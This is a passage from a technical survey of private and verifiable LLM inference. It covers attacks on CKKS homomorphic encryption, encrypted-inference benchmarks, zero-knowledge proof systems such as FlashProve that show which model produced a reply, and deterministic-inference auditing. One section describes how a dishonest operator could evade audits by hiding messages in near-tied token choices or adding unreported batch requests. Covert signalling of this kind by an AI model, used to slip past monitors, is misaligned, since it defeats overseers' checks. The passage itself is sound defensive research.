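The obvious repair is noise flooding, which adds random noise to a result before anyone else sees it. This noise must be large enough to hide the original error. Li and Micciancio warn that an attacker could ask for the same decryption many times and average the answers, so the noise for a given ciphertext should be the same each time. One way is to derive the noise from the ciphertext with a secret key.

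*Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues, Crypto 2022) shows how to apply this repair to any approximate scheme that satisfies IND-CPA. Differential privacy adds just enough noise to a published result to keep it from revealing much about any one secret input.

A rough calculation shows why the repair requires extra precision. Fan and colleagues measured an error of about 10⁻⁴ for a single operation at a typical bootstrapping step. Suppose the client adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. An attacker trying to distinguish two possible errors that differ by 10⁻⁴ has an advantage of about 0.4 × 10⁻⁴/σ. To reduce this to one in a billion, σ would have to be about 40,000, which would make the answer unusable. The server would instead have to compute with about 29 more bits of precision, so that the original error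 became tiny and the added noise stayed tolerable. This needs a larger modulus and slows every operation. A tighter analysis can reduce this overhead, but Li and Micciancio thought flooding might be practical only for a limited number of decryptions.

The size of the original error is also difficult to know. A worst-case bound is safe but usually far too high, so designers are tempted to use an average. If a server adds 10,000 ciphertexts with independent errors of size 1, the errors mostly cancel and the total is around 100. But an attacker who chooses the computation can add one ciphertext to itself 10,000 times. The error is then 10,000, too large for noise chosen to hide an error of 100. Later attacks recovered keys by exploiting this gap between average and worst-case errors. They illustrate the weakness of the average security that the OML papers propose.

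Exact schemes have a related weakness. Their equivalence proof assumes that decryption is wrong only with negligible probability, but faster parameter settings can allow occasional mistakes. In the toy scheme with a spacing of 10, an error of 6 turns 20 into 26, which rounds to 30 and decrypts to 3 instead of 2. An attacker who expected 2 learns that the error was more than 5. According to Black Alps' *The pitfalls of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), a conference talk summary, researchers soon found that all mainstream lattice-based schemes were vulnerable in this setting, and they have disagreed ever since about how to achieve IND-CPA-D in practice.

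### When the leak matters

The defenders of CKKS replied that the attack applies only to some uses. Cheon, Hong and Kim, two of whom had written papers on CKKS, responded within weeks with *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (2020), which examined which applications the attack affects and what the libraries had done about it. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* likewise describes the older definition as possibly too weak for "some special practical applications". The libraries' responses included a warning to keep decrypted results private and code that adds noise. Li and Micciancio confirmed that their attack no longer worked on the updated versions of HElib and PALISADE.

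For a private chat with a language model, the defenders' argument is convincing. The client holds the key, decrypts the answer and doesn't need to send the raw numbers to anyone. Even if the client publishes the reply, the chosen words reveal far less about the errors than the scores behind them would. The hospital example is different because the system exists to give decrypted results to other people. The safety of CKKS therefore depends on how people use it, and a developer who adds a feature for sharing results could expose the key without changing the cryptography.

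### Encrypted language models in 2026

Encrypted inference has become much faster. In 2025, a system called THOR took 602 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-Base, a model with about 110 million weights, on one A100 graphics processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same method on the same type of processor in 24.6 seconds. Both this group and Fan and colleagues have also run encrypted inference on Llama 3 8B, which is about 70 times larger than BERT-Base.

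These two systems process all of a prompt's tokens together, so they can fill the 32,768 slots in each ciphertext. A model writes its reply one token at a time, which leaves many of those slots empty. *Cachemir* (2026) addresses this stage by keeping encrypted intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so the server need not recompute them. Yu and colleagues build on *Cachemir*.

| System | Encrypted work with Llama 3 8B | Hardware | Time |
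|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Read a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Read a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Read a 128-token prompt | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| *Cachemir*, rerun by Yu and colleagues | Write after 512 tokens | One A100 | 8.2 minutes |
| Yu and colleagues | Write after 512 tokens | One A100 | 5.2 minutes |

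The last two rows appear to be times for a single token. At that speed, a reply of 200 tokens would take about 17 hours. Yu and colleagues added up the measured times of separate modules to get these figures, so the time for a complete run might differ. On an ordinary processor instead of the A100, the faster of the two methods takes 2.3 hours.

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, processed 2,048 unencrypted tokens in 1.79 seconds in the benchmarks by Shamir and his co-authors, or 0.11 seconds per 128 tokens. Encryption therefore makes processing a prompt very roughly 1,000 to 3,000 times slower. The hardware differs, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

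Adding processors does not speed up encrypted inference proportionally. When You and colleagues processed a prompt with the whole of Llama 3 8B, eight processors were less than four times as fast as one, partly because some steps must wait for others. For a single layer, computed with a different encrypted algorithm, eight processors were 5.6 to 6.3 times as fast as one.

Different designs also have different bottlenecks. When Fan and colleagues adapted THOR's method to Llama, matrix multiplication took 44 seconds per layer, including 28 seconds to prepare the weights. In *MOAI* (2026), writing one token takes about 24 seconds per layer, about 18 of which are spent multiplying by the large weight matrices. For *Cachemir*, by contrast, Yu and colleagues report that functions such as softmax take more than 70% of the time.

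Yu and colleagues speed up those functions with a second scheme, TFHE, which encrypts numbers one at a time and can look them up in a table. A single table has 2,048 entries and gives only about 11 bits of precision. PEGASUS, an earlier system that used such tables for every nonlinear function, raised perplexity by an average of 116% across four models. Yu and colleagues divide the range into four segments with a table each, interpolate between entries, and switch to TFHE only where this saves time. Their method raises perplexity by an average of 1.4%.

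For Llama 3 8B the increase is 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for *Cachemir*, which uses only CKKS. For DeepSeek-8B the figures are 3.3% and 0.3%, so the extra speed can reduce accuracy. The encrypted model takes minutes per token, which is too slow for whole test collections, so these scores presumably come from simulating its errors without encryption. Direct checks on encrypted runs are still limited. You and colleagues report a relative error of 0.035% in the final activations. Fan and colleagues got the expected next token in three runs of one prompt, but their preprint leaves the perplexity of the encrypted model blank.

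### Splitting the work between two servers

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) avoids most of this overhead by using two servers. Neither server learns anything about the client's prompt as long as the two do not share what they see. Many protocols of this kind split each secret number into two random-looking shares. For example, in arithmetic modulo 97, 20 could be split into 61 and 56, which add up to 20. If each server multiplies its share by 3, the results are 86 and 71, which add up to 60. Functions such as softmax are harder to compute on shares and usually require the parties to exchange messages.

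Gupta and colleagues report that their protocol is about 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, a leading private-inference system from 2024. The servers do no more work than in ordinary inference with the same model, whereas a CKKS server does on the order of a thousand times more. The protocol also handles a much larger model, Llama 2 70B, which a client can use with 179 megabytes of local storage instead of the 140 gigabytes needed to run it locally.

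The client can also verify the answer, using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. Neither SIGMA nor CKKS on its own offers this. Fan and colleagues and Yu and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol but may try to learn the data. A dishonest operator could run a smaller model on the encrypted prompt, and the client would receive a valid ciphertext of the wrong answer.

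In return, the client has to trust that the two operators don't collude. Together they could read the prompt by combining the data they hold, whereas a single CKKS operator would have to break LWE. The protocol is also designed for models with public weights. A company with a secret model would have to give its weights to a second operator, which CKKS doesn't require.

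## Proving which model wrote a reply: FlashProve

Encryption keeps a prompt secret, but it doesn't stop an operator from running a cheaper model than the client paid for. The operator could rule this out by attaching to each reply a proof that a particular model produced it. On 2 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that makes such proofs without revealing the model's weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic had earlier made a public commitment to such a prototype.

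The announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), mentions routing services that secretly substitute another model to save money, and attackers who tamper with a reply on its way to the user. Outside evaluators could also use FlashProve to confirm that the public gets the model they tested. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

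### Committing to the weights

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. FlashProve's proofs use Reed–Solomon codes, as Solberg explains. Such a code turns a list of numbers into a polynomial and evaluates it at many more points than the list has entries. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so changing one number in the list changes most of the encoded version. The provider hashes the encoded list in a tree. It can later reveal a few entries, with the hashes that link them to the top of the tree, and a verifier who picks the entries at random will very probably notice any change.

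Revealed entries could leak the weights, so a hiding commitment mixes random coefficients into the polynomial. For example, f(x) = 20 + r·x modulo 97 hides the secret 20 using a random r. Someone who sees only f(1) = 25 learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits some r. Someone who also sees f(2) = 30 can work out that r = 5 and the secret is 20. More random coefficients let the provider safely reveal more values, but always a finite number.

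This is probably why one FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. With 24 requests in a batch, the provider has to repeat the setup, which takes about 39 minutes, after about 16.5 million requests. Sable's plain tree of hashes has no such limit, but it does not hide the weights.

### An integer version of the model

Proofs in a finite field need exact arithmetic, so FlashProve proves the output of an integer version of the model. Suppose the scale is 16, so each integer is in units of 1/16. An activation of 0.37 becomes 0.37 × 16 = 5.92, which rounds to 6, and a weight of 1.25 becomes exactly 20. Their product is 6 × 20 = 120. Since both factors are in units of 1/16, the product is in units of 1/256 and represents 120/256, or about 0.469, compared with the exact answer of 0.4625.

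An error of this size matters when two tokens have nearly the same score. Suppose one product gives the score of each token:

| | Real numbers | Integers at scale 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.37 × 1.25 = 0.4625 | 6 × 20 = 120 |
| Token B | 0.34 × 1.375 = 0.4675 | 5 × 22 = 110 |

The original model picks B and the integer version picks A. Real scores are sums of thousands of products on finer scales, and many of the errors cancel, but the top scores are often close in ordinary text. Solberg reports that the most probable token differs between FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

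### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a verifier who repeated it would do as much work as the server. FlashProve uses interactive oracle proofs, in which the prover commits to long lists of numbers and the verifier reads a few random entries. Sable uses the sum-check protocol, which relies on the same fact about polynomials and is easy to follow on a small example.

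Suppose the weights are (3, 5), the activations are (6, 2), and all arithmetic is modulo 97. The prover claims that the sum of products 3·6 + 5·2 is 28.

- Both parties extend each list to a straight line that takes the first value at x = 0 and the second at x = 1. The lines are a(x) = 3 + 2x and b(x) = 6 − 4x.
- The prover sends their product, g(x) = 18 − 8x². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 10 = 28.
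- The verifier picks a random x, say 5, and checks that g(5) equals a(5)·b(5). Both are 12 modulo 97.

A prover who falsely claims a total of 30 has to send a polynomial that differs from the true one, because its values at 0 and 1 must add up to 30. The two polynomials have degree at most 2, so they agree at no more than two of the 97 points, and the verifier catches the lie at least 97% of the time. Sable draws these challenges from a set of about 2¹²⁴ numbers, so a lie has almost no chance of passing.

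The method saves no work for a sum of two products, but each round halves the list, so a sum of 4,096 products takes only 12 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs a single value from each extended list. The commitment supplies the value for the weights. The value for the activations becomes a claim about the previous layer. The next sum-check tests that claim, and the process continues backwards through the model to the prompt.

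Normally, the verifier would have to send random challenges to the prover during the proof. To produce a proof that anyone can check later, the prover instead computes each challenge itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. It can't adapt a message to the challenge that follows, because changing the message changes the challenge.

### Looking up the other functions

Softmax, SiLU and rounding are not sums of products, so FlashProve and Sable replace such steps with tables of inputs and outputs. At a scale of 16, a table for SiLU would contain the pairs (6, 4) and (20, 16), since SiLU(0.375) is about 0.222 and SiLU(1.25) is about 0.972. The prover must show that every pair it used appears in the table.

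Sable does this with a method called LogUp. A random combination merges each pair into a single number t. If the prover looked up t₁ twice and t₂ once, the verifier checks at a random X that

1/(X − t₁) + 1/(X − t₁) + 1/(X − t₂) = 2/(X − t₁) + 1/(X − t₂).

The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table row, multiplied by the number of times the prover used that row. A made-up pair adds a fraction on the left that no row can match, so the two sides differ at almost every X.

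However, the counts can wrap around. If a dishonest prover used the same false pair exactly p times, its fractions would add up to p/(X − t), which is zero modulo p, and the equation would still hold. A Sable proof for 16,384 tokens needs about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, more than 300 times its p of two billion, so Solberg splits them into groups of fewer than p. FlashProve works in the Goldilocks field, whose prime is close to 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹). That is too large for any realistic number of lookups to wrap around, and the totals in FlashProve's matrix products also fit easily. Arithmetic in this field is slower because each number takes up twice as many bits.

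### What a proof costs

Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on a third party's 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so each token uses only about 16 billion weights. This is why the prover can run on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory. It streams the weights through the H100 in layer-sized pieces and also needs up to 290 GB of ordinary memory.

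The prover processes about 110 tokens per second, but it only reads most of them and doesn't check their origin. In the main benchmark, each request was a window of 1,024 tokens, and the proof checked only the one token that followed. At that rate, each request takes about nine seconds of processor time. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the team also tried checking every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in speed. The extra checks add little work because a model reading a finished text already computes scores for the next token at every position.

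Each proof is about 19 megabytes, several thousand times the size of the text it covers. The client also downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and doesn't require a graphics processor or access to the weights.

Proving takes about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary inference across all runs, and 94 times at the heaviest load, according to Help Net Security. The baseline is vLLM, a widely used serving program, processing prompts on eight H100s in an 8-bit floating-point format. Writing a token usually takes more processor time than reading one, so the multiple should be lower for requests with long replies. Even so, a provider would need many times its present hardware to prove every reply, so it would more plausibly prove a sample.

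### None of 192 replies matched

Providers normally serve models in floating point, so it matters whether replies generated that way can pass. Anthropic's researchers compared the tokens in 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's top choices. Ticong reports that no reply matched at every position. The researchers did not make full proofs, but a proof that required exact matches would have been impossible for all 192 replies.

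This is unsurprising given the mismatch rates on ordinary text. If the two versions disagreed independently at 6.8% of positions, a reply of 100 tokens would match completely with probability 0.932¹⁰⁰, or about 0.09%. A model may be more certain about its own replies than about text that people wrote, which would lower the mismatch rate. But even at 1%, a reply of 500 tokens would match completely only 0.7% of the time.

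An honest provider therefore can't add FlashProve to an existing service and keep the exact check. A failed match also can't be used to identify fraud, because rounding and a substituted model both cause mismatches. The provider could serve the integer model, so that the reply and the proof come from the same function. But it would have to give up random sampling, because FlashProve covers only greedy decoding. Sable supports sampling because its proof includes the random seed.

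Customers would also want to know whether the integer model is as good as the original. Solberg points out that Anthropic's team ran no task benchmark on FlashProve's integer model. Sable's integer models scored only slightly lower on examinations than the originals, which is encouraging, but they come from a different family and were converted differently.

### The looser policy

FlashProve also has an optional policy that accepts tokens other than the integer model's top choice, within limits that the system's user sets. The simplest such rule would accept any token whose score is close enough to the highest. In the example above, the integer scores were 120 for A and 110 for B, so a margin of 10 would accept B.

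The same margin would let B through if a cheaper model had written it. Under the exact policy, the only reply of a given length that can pass is the one the integer model would have written, so it doesn't matter who wrote the text. With a margin, many replies can pass. If ten positions each independently allowed two tokens, 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, replies would be acceptable. An operator could have a cheaper model write the reply and use the committed model only to score it. Models trained on similar data agree on many tokens, so a wide margin might do little to prevent this.

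A proof under the looser policy therefore shows that the integer model gives the text acceptable scores. Ticong writes that acceptance depends on the configured limits and doesn't establish how the text was generated. Such a proof can still be useful, since text from a much weaker or unrelated model should fall outside tight limits. But a buyer would have to know the limits and how often likely substitutes pass them, and the proof doesn't include that error rate.

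The exact policy has gaps too. It checks only the selected positions, so a proof about one token does not authenticate the rest of the reply. Solberg notes that a truncated reply passes as a complete one, because FlashProve doesn't check why the text ended. The client also needs a trustworthy source for the commitment. Otherwise, a provider could commit to a small model, give it a large model's name, and produce valid proofs. An evaluator who had tested the model against a commitment could publish that commitment, so that clients could check replies against it.

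### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system. Constantin writes that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team stated the key security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. The Lean proofs cover the protocol's soundness, zero knowledge, and completeness (the verifier accepts every honest proof). A slow verifier written in Lean accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

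The fast verifier, written in C++, has no such guarantee. It agreed with the Lean version on every test proof, which is good evidence that it is correct, but the tests could have missed an error. Nobody has formally verified the prover either. A faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights, because zero knowledge depends on the prover adding the right random masks.

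The team also warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may differ. Someone has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they describe the intended system. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports two limits outside those statements. The time taken to make a proof might reveal information about the weights, a risk the team left out of this version, and FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Anthropic describes the repository as an unmaintained research artefact and has announced no plan to use it in its commercial services.

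### Earlier systems and current rivals

In 2024, zkLLM proved the outputs of language models with up to 13 billion weights in under fifteen minutes per inference. It already combined sum-check for matrix products with table lookups for the other functions. It worked in a field with numbers of about 255 bits, so values never came close to wrapping around, but each operation took several machine instructions. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still put the overhead of zero-knowledge verification at thousands of times plain inference, based on zkLLM. By Solberg's measurements, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token.

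VerInf, the only earlier system to prove Llama 4 Maverick, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve would take about nine seconds, so it would be more than 5,000 times as fast if the hardware was comparable.

Attestable, a company that launched on 11 August with $20 million in funding, said that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* lists Attestable's published speed as 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Infobae gives a range of 53 to 77 tokens per second. Attestable labels its published figures alpha results and has released nothing that others could run to check them. Like FlashProve, Attestable converts the matrix multiplications to integers.

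Tokens per second favour models that use fewer weights for each token. Multiplying the speed by the number of weights in use gives a fairer, though still rough, comparison:

| System | Weights used per token | Tokens per second | Product, in trillions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInf | 16 billion | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| FlashProve | 16 billion | 110 | 1.8 |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 | 1.6 |
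| Sable, one text of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 44 | 1.4 |
| Sable, four such texts together | 32 billion | 65 | 2.1 |

The three current systems get surprisingly similar results, although Sable ran on a different processor, an RTX PRO 6000. Attestable's claim is plausible because two groups with public code get similar results, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. The comparison also suggests that proving a model with 400 billion weights on one chip is less remarkable than it sounds, because each token takes only as much work as it would in a much smaller model. Mixtures of experts are not always quick to prove, though. Solberg found that Sable takes 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve per active weight when it proves a mixture of experts from the Qwen3 family.

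The systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers a complete reply of up to 16,384 tokens, including the sampling and where the reply ends. For a 4,096-token text, the proof is about 141 megabytes, roughly seven times as large as a FlashProve proof, and it does not hide the weights. Solberg puts the cost of proving such a request at 6.4 cents. Sable's proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as ordinary computation, compared with 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Sable's lower multiple depends on Solberg's baseline, which is his own serving program for the integer model, and a faster baseline would make the multiple larger.

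Recursion can shrink a large proof by replacing it with a second proof that the verifier would have accepted the first. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025), the work behind ZK-DeepSeek, builds on this technique. Its framework also needs no trusted setup, in which someone generates public values from secret numbers and must then destroy the secrets. Sable does not yet have a recursive layer, but much of Solberg's effort went into reducing the number of hashes that such a layer would have to prove.

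### Proofs that follow the floating-point computation

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) takes the opposite approach to the mismatch and leaves the served model in floating point. Despite its name, it is not an Anthropic project. Its author, Liang Song, is an independent researcher, not the Song who helped invent CKKS.

In this design, the provider commits to the weights it uses and to a bound on the rounding error of each type of operation. The serving program runs as usual and records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. After the reply, the prover commits to the record, and a hash selects blocks at random. For each selected block, the proof recomputes the output from the recorded input and checks that the recorded output matches it within the permitted error.

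Checking each operation from its recorded input keeps the tolerance small. Suppose each of 100 operations can introduce a rounding error of up to 0.001. The final result might be off by 0.1, or much more if later operations magnify the errors, but each recorded output is within 0.001 of the exact result for its recorded input. In tests on five models, Song found no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks, most of them matrix multiplications.

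Song also argues against combining an integer proof with a floating-point service on privacy grounds. An honest provider sometimes cannot make a proof because rounding has changed a token. Whether this happens depends on activations that the proof is supposed to hide, so a client who sends many prompts and notes which ones fail gradually learns something about those activations. Serving the integer model avoids the problem. A looser policy makes failures rarer, but by Song's argument, any failure rate above zero leaks information over enough queries.

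FlashProve gains compatibility but proves a weaker statement. By default, it guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation, measured by compute, is wrong, or at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule. If half the blocks are bad, 105 random samples all miss them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. This leaves a safety margin even if a provider makes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts to find a favourable selection of samples. The full setting takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in all. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the total to 2,073 samples and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

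A provider could therefore replace 49% of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song replies that the usual ways to save money are much coarser. Sending a request to a smaller model makes nearly every block wrong, and the provider saves little by mixing two models because it has to keep both in memory. This is a reasonable answer about cost-cutting, but it doesn't address an attacker who wants to change a few important words.

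The approach is also slow for now. With 153 samples and a weaker error bound of about one in a million, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 600 million weights, took 450 seconds on one graphics processor. FlashProve handles a 1,024-token request in about nine seconds for a model with about 27 times as many active weights, although the hardware and the statements being proved differ. Song's checks on larger models used development settings or published parts of the weights, and the zero-knowledge proof for the fastest version is still incomplete. All the measurements are Song's own.

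Some shortcuts also remain undetected. A provider could set the model's internal values for the earlier text to zero from an early layer onwards, so that every later block agrees with its recorded input. Song estimates that this could avoid about 70% of the work of processing a prompt, with only about 4% of the computation counted as bad. Song excludes it as an exotic attack and has not measured how much it would damage the replies.

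## Making inference reproducible bit for bit

Song's method allows rounding differences but limits them at each step. If honest machines produced identical bits instead, anyone with the model could check a reply by rerunning the model and comparing ordinary hashes. This is fairly realistic because most of the apparent randomness has known causes. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time.

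### Why the same prompt gives different numbers

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Most of these operations add up thousands of numbers, and the kernel splits the additions among many cores. The split determines the order of the additions, and therefore how the result is rounded.

Servers process several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate the effect with rows of four numbers and a chip with two cores. If the batch has only one row, the kernel splits it to keep both cores busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If it has four rows, each core takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Suppose the row is 1000, 4, 4, 4 and the format keeps three significant digits:

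- In the split version, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, 4 + 4 is 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.
- In the unsplit version, each 4 disappears when the core adds it to 1000, so the total is 1000.

The exact sum is 1012. Thinking Machines believes hosted models give varying answers, even with greedy decoding, mainly because the batch size changes. It expects the same problem on other types of processor.

The software version can affect results because each version of a library has its own rules for choosing kernels. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that upgrading CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed one model's activations by 1% to 5%, while upgrading from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

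Results depend on the hardware because each chip fixes part of the order in which numbers are added. An A100 adds products to a running total in groups of eight, and other GPU generations do it differently. Chips also compute exponentials and square roots with their own approximations, which can differ slightly from the correctly rounded answer.

Large models run on several processors at once. In tensor parallelism, the processors share the work within each layer and combine their partial sums, so the number of processors can affect the rounding. In pipeline parallelism, each processor handles whole layers and passes the activations to the next. Cankaya got identical results from pipelines of one, two and four A100s.

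All these effects are repeatable, but atomic additions can give different results from run to run because each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and the finishing order varies. Thinking Machines say that running a language model normally involves no atomic additions, though training can. Cankaya found them only in certain kernels for integer-quantised models.

*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports another exception, in which Nvidia's default attention kernel on an H100 gave varying results for a single prompt alone in the batch. At the 280th step, one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the next lower BF16 value, and a different token ranked first. Turning that kernel off solved the problem. Qi and colleagues did not establish the cause, so a checker needs to test each kernel rather than assume it is repeatable.

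One changed token is enough to change the rest of a reply. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal load. The two replies to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but very few tokens matched after it.

Recording the seed makes deliberate random sampling repeatable, as in Sable. The server also has to tie the random numbers to the request rather than to its place in the batch, which can change when another request finishes. Zhao and colleagues did this and ran 32 prompts on each of three large models, first one at a time and then in a batch of 32. All tokens and probabilities matched, although each reply was at most eight tokens long.

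### Batch-invariant kernels

In September 2025, Thinking Machines gave the language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other eight with "New York City".

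Thinking Machines then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

Thinking Machines used one kernel configuration for matrix multiplication at all batch sizes, which was about 20% slower than Nvidia's library. Attention is harder, because each new token requires sums over all earlier tokens, and a single long request may need many cores. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, or into a different number of pieces if more cores are free. Thinking Machines instead fixed the size of the pieces. At 256 tokens per piece, 1,000 tokens always make three full pieces and one of 232.

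In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than with ordinary kernels. Cankaya quotes a throughput loss of about 20% for this work, but that figure covers only matrix multiplication.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another widely used serving program, adopted the kernels. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), SGLang's version reduced the overhead to about 34%. *Vosti* (2026), which aims to prove that a serving program is deterministic rather than test for it, notes that vLLM and DeepSeek also have deterministic modes in production software.

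### The cost in production

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reports much lower costs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) claims "minimal performance overhead" for a complete set of batch-invariant kernels. For writing tokens, DeepSeek uses two different kernels that add numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing the result. This suggests that a company willing to write its own kernels can avoid most of the slowdown, but the claim is DeepSeek's own. Other groups measured much larger losses in the public serving programs:

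| Method | Measured by | Compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang, deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues | Up to 56% less throughput |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | Zhao and colleagues | Up to 74% less throughput |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | Qi and colleagues | About 120% to 150% more time |
| vLLM with fixed-width rows | Qi and colleagues | 5% to 7% more time on average |

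All three groups were promoting alternatives to batch-invariant kernels, so they had a reason to emphasise the kernels' overhead. But they used the programs that most operators without their own kernel team would use.

The loss can also affect users who don't need reproducible replies. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931. When the eleventh request instead needed a deterministic reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415.

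The alternatives keep the fast kernels and control the conditions they run under. With most kernels, a request's result does not depend on its position in the batch as long as the batch size stays the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore process each prompt alone and, while writing replies, pad every batch to 256 places with dummy entries. This gave 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. With only one active request, however, the method was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places, so it is a poor choice for a quiet server.

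Qi and colleagues fix the batch size and give each request a row of fixed width. Their paired runs always produced the same tokens with this method, but only 53% did with ordinary batching. The average overhead in the table comes from short replies in batches of four. In a separate code-editing test, the method took 44% longer than ordinary batching because it needed more padding.

In Gond and colleagues' system, the server generates tokens in the ordinary way, then recomputes them in fixed-size groups before releasing them. If a token differs, the server returns to the last one that matched. More than half of the requests never needed correction. Requests that don't need a reproducible reply can skip the check.

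These three methods guarantee matching replies only within one deployment. Someone checking a reply elsewhere needs the same processor type, software and settings.

### Recording the conditions

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes leaving the kernels unchanged and recording the conditions they run under. The proposal is meant for auditing a data centre whose operator will cheat if unlikely to be caught, for example under an agreement between rival states to limit AI development. Such an operator could exploit a check that allows for rounding by hiding messages in its choices between nearly tied tokens, or by adding unreported requests to a batch and blaming the changed numbers on noise.

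To find out which conditions matter, Cankaya rented several types of Nvidia processor from two cloud companies and ran unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another common program for running models. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared the token probabilities, and also the activations where the software allowed it. When comparing how replies were generated under different conditions, Cankaya fed both runs the same tokens so that an early difference in the text could not affect later steps.

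With all conditions fixed and no atomic additions, repeated runs gave exactly the same numbers. Different A100 cards agreed with each other, even when they came from different companies. The number of other requests in the batch could change a result, but their content never did. An operator would therefore have to record five things:

- the type of processor
- the exact weights, in their quantised form
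- how the model is split across processors
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size each time the model runs

The first four rarely change while a service is running. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one integer per run of the model. If the server processes some prompts and generates replies to others in the same run, it also has to record each request's stage and length.

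The operator also stores a hash of one set of late activations, such as the last layer's output for the final token. Nearly all of the earlier computation affects these activations, so the operator doesn't need to store the rest. The auditor repeats the computation under the recorded conditions, and the check passes if the hashes match and fails otherwise.

The auditor doesn't need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and adds and rounds numbers in the same way as several Nvidia chips, including the order of additions. For exponentials, it uses a 4-gigabyte table of the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input. In a test on one attention block of Qwen3-4B with 4,000 tokens, all of the emulator's roughly 71 million values matched those from an A100.

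Cankaya also reproduced the complete model on an A100, but only for texts of 32 and 250 tokens. On an H100 with 100 tokens, 38% of the values in one operation were wrong because Nvidia's library had switched to a proprietary kernel that the emulator doesn't cover. The emulator doesn't yet handle mixtures of experts, although Cankaya expects supporting them to require no new kinds of arithmetic.

### Rounding as a signature

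Cankaya argues that exact checking makes rounding errors, otherwise an obstacle, useful as evidence of how the operator ran the model. If the operator reports a batch of eight requests but secretly adds four more, the last digits may change, and then the hash will no longer match.

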